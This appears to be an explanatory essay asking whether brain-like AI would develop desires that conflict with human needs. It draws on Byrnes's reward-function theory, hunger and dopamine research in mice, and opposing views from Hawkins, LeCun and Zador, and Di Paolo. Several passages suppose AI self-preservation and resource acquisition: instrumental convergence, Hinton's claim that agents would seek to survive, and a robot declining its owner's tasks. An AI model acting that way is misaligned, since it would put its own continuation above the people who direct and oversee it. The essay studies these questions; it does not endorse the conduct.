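# Would a brain-like AI develop desires that conflict with human needs, and what would it need to act on them?

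## What do "brain-like", "desire" and "capacity to act" mean here?

A brain-like AI is an artificial system whose learning, planning or motivation works on principles taken from the brain. No one has yet built one that matches a person, and researchers disagree about how safe it would be to live alongside one. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap written mainly by neuroscientists, treats humans as an attractive model for safe machines because humans explore the world with some care, cooperate, and usually grasp what other people mean. Steven Byrnes, in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, expects the likeness to cause trouble. He argues that a machine that learns as the brain does will care about whatever its builders' code makes rewarding, and that nobody knows what code to write.

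Two questions follow. Would such a machine come to want things that its designers did not intend and that clash with what people need? And what abilities, tools and access would it need before such a desire became dangerous? They belong together because half of the combination is usually harmless. A caged tiger may want to eat its keeper and cannot. A parked bulldozer can flatten a house and wants nothing. (Somebody can climb into the bulldozer, of course, but then the desire in question is the driver's.)

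### Four degrees of brain-likeness

"Brain-like" covers very different machines, and each would get its desires from a different source. The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing a brain are useful for grading how brain-like a machine is: the computational level (what problem it solves), the algorithmic level (what procedure it uses) and the implementation level (what physical machinery it runs on). Mineault and colleagues use these levels to sort research programmes, but the levels work just as well for machines.

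*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a copied brain, or emulation, from a simulation. Both match the original's outputs, but an emulation does so by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The same distinction applies to desires. The diary model could write convincingly about wanting a drink, whereas an emulation would contain whatever state made the writer get up and pour one.

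The nearest examples come from flies. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete wiring map, or connectome, of the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly, the largest brain map so far. The startup Eon Systems claims to have gone further by connecting an emulation of over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. "Emulation" is a generous word for this, because a wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay. Eon's published brain model rests on 2024 work by Philip Shiu and colleagues. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that they gave every neuron the same electrical parameters and took the strength of each connection from the wiring map, multiplied by one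 constant that they tuned by trial and error. Discussing the fly demonstrations that spread on social media after the new map appeared, Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly.

No one has yet mapped the wiring of a whole mammal brain. The largest dense reconstruction in a mouse covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues add that current models largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling (by dopamine, for instance) that changes how whole circuits behave. This omission matters for the study of desire because some of those chemicals are central to motivation.

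An algorithm modelled on the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, keeps the brain's way of learning but leaves out most of its anatomy. Byrnes argues that the cortex learns from scratch, with almost no built-in knowledge, while older structures underneath supply the drives. The claim is contested. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins as probable allies, and most evolutionary psychologists as opponents. In Byrnes's hypothetical example, a programmer following this design writes the learning algorithm and then has to supply a reward function, the rule that assigns a number to what happens and so defines what counts as good for the system. Nobody has invented the full algorithm yet. But the question about desire is most pressing for this kind of machine, because it could have a human's power to learn without any of a human's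 drives. An emulation would keep the drives of the brain it copied.

A cognitive architecture copies the brain's division of labour at the computational level. One module stores memories, another plans and another ranks outcomes, though the code inside each may not resemble neural tissue at all. Today's software agents are a partial example. In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton report that most modern AI agents already have components for reasoning, planning, memory and tool use, and they name the programming agent Claude Code among the digital agents now in use. But these agents have little motivation of their own. People still mostly supply the goal, as a passenger gives a driverless car its destination, and the system works out the sub-goals and the steps.

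A large language model that has only been trained to predict text is brain-like only loosely. It has layers of simple connected units, which early researchers based on neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on several scales, and ordinary artificial networks get the lowest grade for cell types, because they have only one, and for timing, because they don't model it. Byrnes argues that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly by imitating human text, which makes them a different class of algorithm from a cortex-like learner, so their good behaviour is no guide to how such a learner would behave. If he is right, any bad behaviour they show is a poor guide too. The size of this difference today is debatable, because developers also adjust language models with rewards after the initial training on text.

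### Three accounts of desire

Philosophers do not agree on a theory of desire. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, finds three main views among those who study it as a natural phenomenon: what makes something a desire is that it leads to action, that it involves pleasure, or that it lets the creature learn from reward.

The action account is the most widely held. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) associates the philosopher Michael Smith with a version in which an organism desires an outcome if it tends to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring that outcome about. The reference to belief excludes tendencies such as a stutter, which a woman can have without wanting to stutter. A woman who wants a mango will open the fridge, walk to the shop or ask a friend, depending on where she believes the mangoes are. Pettit's *Desire* (1998) describes this approach as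 characterising desire by its role alongside belief, whatever feeling comes with it.

Timothy Schroeder defends a rival account in *Three Faces of Desire*. The faces are action, pleasure and reward, and he takes reward to be the essential one. For him, to desire an outcome is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. When the outcome seems to come about, the brain's reward system sends out a signal that changes later behaviour. Desire normally causes action and pleasure, but a creature could have desires without either. Something unable to move or feel might therefore still desire sunny days, which can be hard to accept, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Schroeder ends up treating the desire for food as a mere means to keeping blood sugar, salt and the like at their set-points. The reviewer thinks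 it a stretch to describe a hungry child reaching for a roll in that way. Schroeder kept the core of the theory in *In Praise of Desire*, a later book with Nomy Arpaly, in which neither motivation nor feeling is essential to desire, according to the same journal's review of that book.

In everyday speech, a desire is closer to a felt craving. In a more careful philosophical version, to desire an outcome is to be prone to pleasure when it seems to have come about and to displeasure when it seems not to have. Galen Strawson, who defends this view, holds that desire requires consciousness, and that a being born unable to act could have desires as long as it had feelings. On this account, a machine that cannot feel cannot have desires. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think AI agents have such experiences, though they add that science understands very little about consciousness.

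The argument that a machine might be dangerous depends only on the action account, because harm comes from what a system does. A machine that reliably picks the actions it expects to lead to some outcome will tend to produce that outcome, whether or not it feels anything. If a machine felt cravings but could never act on them, it would raise moral questions about how we treat machines, but it would threaten nobody. So in both questions, a desire is an internal state, felt or not, that combines with beliefs to move a system towards some outcomes and away from others.

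The usual objections to the action account lose much of their force here. Some philosophers object that judgements of what is good or obligatory can also move a person to act, so the account lumps them together with desires. That distinction makes little practical difference to someone in the machine's way. Schroeder's objection that habits also produce action is more relevant. A habit follows much the same course each time, so blocking it may be enough to stop it, whereas a system with a desire tries another route. Anyone who claims to have found a desire in a machine should therefore be able to show some flexibility in how it pursues its goal, which a single odd action can't establish.

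### Hunger, a job and a bus ticket

An innate drive, such as hunger, is a built-in signal that makes some situations rewarding or aversive before the creature has learned anything. A learned goal, such as getting a job at the post office, is an outcome that a system has come to pursue through experience. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues only because it helps achieve another goal. For example, someone who wants a bus ticket to get to work will stop wanting it if a friend offers a lift, even though they still want the job.

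A goal can move from one class to another. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives from Schroeder's theory, an infant wants a full stomach and a dry bottom from the start. The mother's presence regularly comes before both, so reward-based learning leads the child to want her presence for its own sake, whether or not the child has noticed that she is useful. Something similar may happen to the postal clerk, who took the job for the money and still turns up after inheriting a fortune. Working out what someone wants now therefore requires knowing their history as well as their innate drives.

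Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, puts these ideas into mathematical form. At each step the system is in a state (a position on a Go board, say), takes an action (a move) and receives a reward, which is the number that the reward function assigns to what happened. The system's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward that the system can expect from that point on if it keeps to its policy:

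V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and so on. E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training changes the policy so that the expected total goes up. According to Chai and Railton, the Go program AlphaGo played many games against itself, tracked wins and losses, and so developed policies for maximising expected reward in the long run.

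The bus ticket shows why value matters. Suppose that buying it gives a reward of −2, the ride gives 0, arriving at work gives 10, and γ is 0.9. The value at the ticket machine is then −2 + 0 + 0.81 × 10, or 6.1. A learner that estimates value will therefore buy the ticket, even though the reward function gives no positive reward for tickets, while a learner that looked only at the next reward never would. But value depends on there being some reward. Byrnes writes that if the reward function of MuZero, a program that combines reinforcement learning with planning, always returned zero, the program would produce random outputs forever.

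### Conflict without malice

A desire conflicts with human needs when the system's goal and what people need cannot both be achieved, even if the system has no hatred of people. For example, a machine trying to finish a long calculation could compete with a hospital for electricity during a shortage without having any attitude toward the patients. Byrnes fears this kind of callous indifference. He argues that a brain-like AI with the wrong reward function would not care whether its programmers, or anyone else, lived or died.

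AI researchers use the word misalignment for a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its designers or users want it to pursue. Misalignment and conflict with human needs often go together, but either can occur alone. A machine that developed an unplanned desire to find prime numbers would be misaligned, but it might harm no one. Conflict without misalignment is also possible, as when a machine faithfully serves a tyrant and endangers everyone else. The prime-number machine is more worrying if instrumental convergence is true, meaning that many different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful, such as surviving and acquiring resources. Searching for ever larger primes takes electricity, for example, so the machine would have a reason to secure a supply.

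### Capacity to act

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree and are willing to grant a little of it to a sponge larva, which swims towards light and dodges immediate threats, and to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room. An agent's capacity to act is the competence, affordances and resources that together let it carry out what it wants. An affordance is an action that the system's situation makes available to it, such as sending an email, running code or moving an arm. Affordances can change while the system stays the same, for example when somebody gives a program a password or when that password expires.

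An actuator is any channel through which a system changes the world, such as a motor, a network connection or words that a person reads. Chai and Railton describe software in a pair of smart glasses that monitors a task from the wearer's point of view and gives instructions, which the wearer carries out by hand. The software needs no limbs as long as somebody follows its advice. Byrnes argues that intelligence does not depend on having a whole working body, citing Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), an acclaimed author and poet who had lifelong quadriplegia. Nolan's career also shows how much a person can do through words.

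Desire and the capacity to act are harder to separate in a real machine than in the tiger and the bulldozer. Chai and Railton count having goals as one of seven capacities that make up agency, along with representing the world, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning and working without outside control. Several of these affect both what a system can desire and what it can achieve. A system that cannot represent a future outcome cannot desire it in the action sense. Better prediction and planning let it aim at more distant and elaborate outcomes, and also make it more likely to succeed. A designer who strengthens the planning module may therefore change both what the system wants and what it can do.

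## Where do a brain's desires come from?

Hunger is innate, but people have to learn to want to visit a particular bakery. To work out what a brain-like machine would want, Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed an explanation of how innate drives lead to such specific desires. In *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), he divides the brain into a large part that learns and a small part that supplies the drives.

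### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

Byrnes's Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain's volume. It includes the cortex, the memory-storing hippocampus, the cerebellum at the back of the head, and the striatum, a set of deep structures that helps select actions. According to his *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026), all of these start out useless to the animal, like an artificial neural network with random connection strengths. Genes still give the cortex learning rules, a large-scale wiring plan and settings such as how fast each area learns, so Byrnes does not consider it a blank slate.

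The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and it works from birth. In a *Book review* of Gareth Leng's book on the hypothalamus, Byrnes compares what the hypothalamus contains to a company's tax software, where a programmer has written rules such as "if the state is Texas, attach this form". A similar rule for starvation would produce hunger, make eating more rewarding and reduce the sex drive. The human hypothalamus has a volume of about four cubic centimetres, and Byrnes guesses, with low confidence, that its rules would fit into a few thousand lines of rough code.

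Some of these rules act on the body directly, and others train the Learning Subsystem by sending it rewards. Byrnes uses differences in these rewards to explain how similar learning machinery can produce such different animals. In his deliberately oversimplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards high social status.

An innate rule can refer only to something the genes can locate in advance. Mice run from an expanding dark blob overhead, which is often a bird. The visual cortex may well learn to recognise such blobs, but the genes cannot specify which of its neurons will do this, so they cannot connect those neurons to an escape circuit. Byrnes argues that this is why the brainstem has its own visual system. The appeal of a bakery is harder to explain, because no innate circuit detects bakeries, yet the reward system must somehow make the thought of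 one attractive.

Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors, probably located mostly in the striatum. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk explains how they would work. Each one receives input from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem and learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as a reward or goosebumps. Inputs gain or lose influence depending on whether they improve the prediction. Eventually a learned idea can set off an innate response, even though the innate circuit contains no representation of the idea. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors. Nobody has confirmed the scheme, and the essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

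### From an empty stomach to a particular shop

When a person skips lunch, their energy stores fall, levels of hormones such as leptin and ghrelin change, and a small group of cells at the base of the hypothalamus becomes more active. Biologists call these cells AgRP neurons, after agouti-related peptide, a chemical they release. Most of what we know about what happens next comes from studies of mice.

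Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, used light to switch on hunger neurons in well-fed mice. They stimulated the neurons for an hour with no food present, then turned off the light and brought food. The mice ate almost as much as they did after an overnight fast. Even one minute of stimulation raised their intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. In another test, the mice had to press a lever more and more times for each pellet. After stimulation, they pressed the working lever 223 times on average and a dummy lever 28 times.

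Chen and colleagues included the delay because earlier recordings had shown that AgRP neurons go quiet within seconds when a mouse sees or smells food, often before the first bite. This made it hard to see how the neurons could drive eating at all. Chen and colleagues propose that the neurons' activity causes a lasting change in how rewarding food is. The lever test also shows that hunger can lead mice to use a skill they learned earlier.

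In a 2026 preprint, *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues measured dopamine release in part of the striatum while they activated AgRP neurons. Average dopamine levels did not rise when the cage had no food in it. When food appeared, the dopamine response was much larger than usual. The response to a plastic tube did not increase, and the response to cocaine shrank. AgRP activity also roughly halved the rate of inhibitory inputs to the dopamine neurons, from 1.32 to 0.62 per second. Hunger seems to reduce the inhibition of these neurons, so that food has a bigger effect on them.

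What counts as food depends partly on experience. When Bacharach and colleagues gave the mice an unfamiliar chocolate-flavoured pellet, the boosted response was modest at first and grew substantially once the animals knew the pellets. Mice also learn which places predict food. Reed, Reichenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, start from the finding that animals can later eat more in a place that reliably predicts food, but that this effect develops only if they are hungry. Hunger in that place is not enough, however. *Control of non-homeostatic feeding in sated mice using associative learning* compared fasted mice that found food during training with fasted mice that found none, and attributed the effect mainly to the food.

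Byrnes's theory can explain how the woman gets from hunger to a plan. Once, when she was hungry, she ate a cheese roll at a bakery on Mill Street. Her Steering Subsystem responded to the taste and the calories, and her Thought Assessors strengthened their inputs from whatever was active in her cortex at the time, including the smell, the shop sign and the street. Now she is hungry again. When she thinks of Mill Street, the predicted reward is high, so she keeps thinking about it and starts to plan the trip. If the bakery is shut, she can try the supermarket.

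The Effective Altruism Forum post *Social agency* objects to the planning step in Byrnes's example of someone ordering a Swedish princess cake. It attributes the order to an association, picked up from other people, between thinking about food and ordering it. That could well be true of much human eating. But the association would be little help to someone who found the bakery locked, unless they had learned another one for locked bakeries. To the extent that they can work out what to do next, Byrnes is right about the planning.

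AgRP neurons play an outsized part in hunger, but hunger has no single location in the brain, according to The Transmitter. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* reports that mice starve if they lose these neurons as adults but eat almost normally if they lose them soon after birth. A young brain can apparently develop the drive another way. Results in adults also vary, and *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* notes that some experiments have found no reduction in eating.

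### What dopamine teaches

In recordings from monkeys that Wolfram Schultz and others made in the 1990s, dopamine neurons fired when fruit juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a light reliably came before the juice, the neurons fired at the light instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment when it was due. These neurons were therefore not simply registering juice. Their activity looked like the reward prediction error in reinforcement learning, which is the difference between how well things are going and how well the learner expected them to go:

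δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the learner has just left and s′ is the state it has moved to. V(s) and V(s′) are its current estimates of their values, r is the reward received on the way, and γ again makes later rewards count for less. The error, δ, is positive if things turned out better than expected. The learner then corrects its estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α is the fraction of the error corrected in each update. Suppose eating the cheese roll gives a reward of 10, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and every value starts at zero. On the woman's first visit, she goes from being in the bakery to having eaten, which ends the episode. The error is 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0, or 10, so the value of being in the bakery rises from 0 to 5.

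On her second visit, an error occurs before she eats. Walking from the street corner into the bakery brings no reward, but the bakery is now worth 5, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0, or 4.5. The corner's value rises to 2.25, although she has never been fed there. She eats again, and the bakery's value rises to 7.5. If the rolls have run out on her third visit, the error in the bakery is 0 − 7.5, and its value falls to 3.75. Repeated over many steps, the rule can make a long chain of actions worth taking even if they bring no reward themselves.

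The equation doesn't specify where r comes from. In Byrnes's theory, the Steering Subsystem computes it, sometimes using what the animal has learned. In the Asterisk essay's example, a young songbird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memory. When the bird sings to a potential mate, these error signals are suppressed and the song stops changing. Real brains also use more than one teaching signal. A fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of its learning centre.

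### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "liking", the pleasure response to a reward, from "wanting", the motivation to go and get it. He uses the quotation marks to show that neither process has to be conscious. His decades of research suggest that dopamine drives "wanting" more than "liking", so it is misleading to call it a pleasure chemical.

Berridge measures "liking" in animals by their facial reactions. Rats and human babies lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. Berridge and Terry Robinson gave rats a toxin that destroyed almost all the dopamine supply to the striatum. The rats stopped eating, and would have starved next to their food without a feeding tube. But they licked their lips as usual when the experimenters put sugar water into their mouths. Susana Peciña and colleagues, including Berridge, later studied mutant mice with unusually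 high dopamine. These mice ran faster towards a sweet reward, but their facial reactions showed no extra enjoyment of it. Injecting opioid drugs into certain tiny areas of a rat's brain does increase the licking.

Another experiment conflicts with the simple learning rule above. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a lever's appearance meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to keep away from it. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats severely salt-deficient, which they had never been before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted the salt in their new state. A stored value like the one in the bakery example could not have changed so fast, because it changes only when a new experience produces an error. The rats must have combined what they knew about the lever with their present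 need. This fits a theory in which the Steering Subsystem reassesses learned predictions according to the state of the body.

When Bacharach and colleagues silenced dopamine neurons each time a hungry mouse approached food, the mice ate much less but approached just as often. The silencing began only after a mouse had started its approach, so the experiment could not test what made it start. The result is therefore only weak evidence that some parts of "wanting" don't need dopamine.

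Of the philosophical accounts of desire, the action account fits Berridge's "wanting" and the pleasure account fits his "liking", and a rat can have either with little of the other. A rat's facial reactions can't show whether it feels anything. But lowering or raising dopamine changed the rats' pursuit of rewards and left their signs of enjoyment mostly unchanged, which makes it easier to believe that a machine could pursue outcomes without enjoying them.

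### Patients who stop starting things

In 1984 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three patients who had recovered from toxic damage to the brain. They had few or no movement problems and their intellect was normal, but they did almost nothing unless someone prompted them. Scans showed damage to the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, on both sides of the brain. Most of the damage was in the globus pallidus, through which much of the striatum's output passes. Laplane and Bruno Dubois later described a man who stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawnmower, unable to begin mowing, but who moved as soon as his son told him to.

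Neurologists have several names for the condition, including auto-activation deficit, loss of psychic self-activation and athymhormia, the term Michel Habib uses. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* describes patients who have almost no initiative, lose interest in what used to motivate them and report a "mental emptiness". External stimulation temporarily reverses the inertia. Follow-up studies have found little long-term recovery of self-started action.

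The most informative test is from 2008, when Liane Schmidt and colleagues asked 13 of these patients, and 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were off medication, to squeeze a handgrip. The two groups performed alike when told how hard to squeeze. Their skin also responded similarly to the sums of money on offer, which suggests that the money still mattered in some way to the patients with auto-activation deficit. But when a harder squeeze earned more money, these patients did not adjust their grip to the amount at stake. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* similarly describes the disorder as a broken association between reward and behaviour that leaves emotional processing intact.

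*The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring*, however, lists flattened emotion and loss of pleasure among the usual symptoms, so the damage may affect more than the last step from value to action. Patients also often have problems with planning and self-control, although some have no cognitive impairment. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a stroke patient who lost initiative, had executive problems of this kind and also produced false memories. About a third of patients with Parkinson's disease have apathy, and they later develop dementia more often than the rest, according to *Neurocognitive Psychiatric and Neuropsychological Alterations in Parkinson’s Disease*.

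The purest cases show that an adult can lose nearly all initiative and still have normal test scores. They cannot show that a machine could become intelligent without any drives, because these patients acquired their knowledge over decades of ordinary motivation. The scores also measure intelligence only when someone else provides the initiative, since an examiner who asks a question and waits for an answer supplies the outside stimulation that the patient lacks.

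The lesions also leave most of the Steering Subsystem in place. The hypothalamus and brainstem still regulate the body, and two of Laplane's three patients had repetitive, compulsion-like habits. The connection between reward and action has failed in these patients, but their cortex is not running on its own.

### Is it the lizard brain again?

Byrnes's division of the brain resembles the triune brain, a discredited model that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. According to this model, evolution first produced a reptilian brain, then added an emotional "limbic system" around it and finally a rational neocortex on top. But the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three. Byrnes calls the triune theory rubbish and admits that his own looks suspiciously like it.

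He argues that early vertebrates already had both subsystems, a simpler learner and a simpler steering system, and that both have grown more elaborate since. He sees the same arrangement in fruit flies, whose smell signals go both to a learning centre and to the lateral horn, a separate region that fits his picture of innate responses. The biggest change in our ancestors was in the relative size of the two subsystems. The telencephalon, which consists mostly of cortex and striatum, makes up 22% of a frog's brain, 51% of a chicken's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a human's.

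This answers the evolutionary objection. It also drops the old story's moral struggle between a reasonable cortex and a brutish lizard brain, since Byrnes thinks the wish to understand the universe ultimately comes from the Steering Subsystem, just as hunger does. Jeff Hawkins makes much the same division in the older vocabulary but draws more comforting conclusions about machines from it. But Byrnes's theory depends on the learning regions starting without knowledge, and their size is little evidence either way.

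### How much of the cortex comes pre-wired?

Byrnes counts among his opponents evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think evolution built specialised mental modules. He puts the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum on the same side. Others compare evolution to the pretraining of a neural network. On this view, a baby's cortex already contains useful behaviour, and experience only refines it.

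Evidence from newborns should help answer this question. Byrnes cites Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control a baby's movements at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. He acknowledges that such evidence is hard to interpret. Researchers still dispute whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, because newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months, a baby has had about four million waking seconds to learn, and learning may start in the womb. These are fair reasons for caution about calling an early ability innate, but they also make Byrnes's own hypothesis hard to refute.

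In a separate argument, Byrnes doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify the exact connections of each of the roughly 50 billion granule cells in the adult cerebellum. If their fine wiring is random, any circuit that receives their output has to learn what it means. This is persuasive for the cerebellum, but in the cortex, random connections at the smallest scale could coexist with larger patterns that favour some kinds of behaviour from the start.

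The Asterisk essay adds some anatomical support. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of its distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if most species-specific instructions were in those regions, though it doesn't rule out a few in the cortex. Byrnes says he is confident mainly because he has been able to explain so many facts about the mind by assuming he is right, but that kind of success tends to persuade the person doing the explaining more than their opponents.

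The dispute matters to anyone who wants to copy the cortex without the brain's drives. If evolution built some preferences into the cortex itself, a faithful copy could have desires that nobody chose to include.

### Desires as predictions

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, explains desires without a separate reward signal. It describes the brain as making predictions and reducing their errors by changing either its beliefs or the world. For example, if a person's brain predicts a body temperature of 37°C and they feel cold, they can make the prediction come true by putting on a coat. On this theory, to want something is to have a model that predicts one will observe it.

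When the system chooses a plan, it compares what the plan would probably bring about with these built-in expectations. One part of the calculation, often called risk, is:

D = Σ q(o) ln[q(o)/p(o)]

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. Here q(o) is the probability of an outcome if the system follows the plan, and p(o) is the probability its preferences assign to that outcome. A smaller D means a better match between the two. Suppose the hungry woman's preferences assign 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. Staying at home gives her a 0.2 chance of being fed, and going to the bakery gives her a 0.8 chance. D is then about 1.36 for staying and 0.04 for going, so she goes. The full theory adds a term favouring plans that reduce uncertainty, which can produce something like curiosity.

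The bakery trip looks the same as it did under reinforcement learning, and the mathematics is similar because the logarithm of p(o) acts much like a reward. Something still has to set the 0.9, which could be evolution in an animal or a programmer in a machine. To that extent, active inference moves Byrnes's innate drives to another part of the system but doesn't remove the need for them.

The theories make different predictions when a system learns its preferences. In some versions of active inference, a system comes to prefer whatever it usually observes, even if nothing ever rewarded it. In the abstract of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes states that every human desire comes directly or indirectly from an innate reward function. If he is right, a learner built with that function left blank would want nothing. A system that learned its preferences from familiarity could still come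 to want things to stay as they were.

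## Could a machine have the intelligence without the desires?

If every desire starts in the hypothalamus and brainstem, as Byrnes believes, then copying only the cortex should produce a machine that understands a great deal without wanting anything. Jeff Hawkins is trying to build a machine on the cortex's principles, and he expects it to be much like that. Others reach similar conclusions without relying on brain anatomy. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argue that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, which machines have not been through. Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that nothing can care about anything unless it has to work to keep existing.

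### A map has no destination

In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Jeff Hawkins*, Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. In his theory, the human cortex contains about 150,000 columns, and each one learns its own models. Columns that receive touch and columns that receive vision exchange signals until they identify the same object, such as a water bottle. The combined model lets a person predict what would happen if they twisted the cap, much as an architect can use a model of a house to judge the view from the garage before construction.

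Learning a model of the world does not involve favouring one outcome over another. Hawkins compares the model to a map, which people can use to solve problems but which has no intentions. He thinks the desire to live evolved long ago and has little to do with intelligence, since the hummingbird in his garden cares about its offspring too. A machine would want to live only if somebody built in that desire. A very smart car might learn its owner's habits and the customs of pedestrians, but he does not expect it to grow tired of driving.

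He calls AI a dangerous technology that people could use badly, and he is frightened of anything that copies itself, because an engineered virus could wipe out humanity with no intelligence at all. But he denies that an intelligent machine will come up with goals of its own and stop caring about ours. He says he is confident of this because he understands the mechanism. A computer cannot decide to give itself another register (a small internal store for data), whatever software it runs, and he thinks the limits of a cortex-like machine are just as knowable. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a register is a fixed piece of hardware, whereas the goals of a learning system, if it has any, can change as it learns.

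Part of the disagreement with Hawkins is about words. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) calls a system an artificial intelligence only if it tries to accomplish goals by acting in the world. By that definition, an artificial cortex on a laboratory bench isn't an AI until somebody gives it goals and a way to act on them. Hawkins and Omohundro could agree about everything that cortex does and still disagree about whether an AI must want things.

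### Horns and elephants

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, the AI researcher LeCun and the neuroscientist Zador use evolution to argue that a machine could be intelligent without wanting to dominate. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them gain social rank and leave more offspring. LeCun and Zador think this history leads us to confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal in a fight but don't make it want to fight. Natural selection gave even the simplest organisms an instinct to survive. LeCun and Zador conclude that the intelligence of AI systems can serve whatever goals we choose, because these systems did not go through natural selection.

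LeCun and Zador's best evidence is a comparison between the sexes. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, although males sometimes fight over them. Males and females of one species are presumably about equally intelligent, so something else must explain the difference, and they suggest testosterone. These are only a few observations, but they make it hard to believe that intelligence alone creates a desire for power.

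The argument does not rule out other desires. LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so their intelligent machine has a goal from the start. A machine with no urge to dominate could still do harm if people gave it a bad goal or specified a good one carelessly. And if machines do not inherit aggression because they never evolved, they do not inherit sympathy or a sense of fairness either.

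### A robot with something to lose

Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, works in the enactive approach, which traces all thinking back to the way living things keep themselves going. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* introduces the idea with a single cell. The cell's chemical reactions make the parts that carry out those reactions, including the membrane that separates the cell from its surroundings. Francisco Varela and Humberto Maturana named this autopoiesis, meaning self-creation.

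In 2005 Di Paolo noticed that autopoiesis involves two opposing requirements. A cell must take in matter and energy to keep producing itself, but it must also keep much of the world out to remain distinct from its surroundings. No fixed setting satisfies both, so the cell has to sense its own condition and the conditions outside, and let things through accordingly. Some things are therefore good for the cell and others bad. On the enactive view, caring begins here, and human concerns are a more elaborate form of it.

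A chatbot has no such stake in what it does. If it gives a terrible answer, its network stays intact and other people still pay for its electricity. Di Paolo does not rule out a machine that does have a stake, and he describes a robot whose skills fade unless it uses them. Activity can make the robot overheat, so it also has to manage its temperature and energy, and it needs those same skills to carry out the actions that restore it. Its existence is precarious because each part depends on the others, all of them depend on the surroundings, and nothing guarantees that any of this will continue. Such a robot might ask to postpone a job on a hot day to avoid overheating.

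This view conflicts with that of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who told Quanta that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create sub-goals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals we gave it. Di Paolo thinks a system that really cared would put its own existence ahead of its owner's tasks. He used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably decline to go to Mars.

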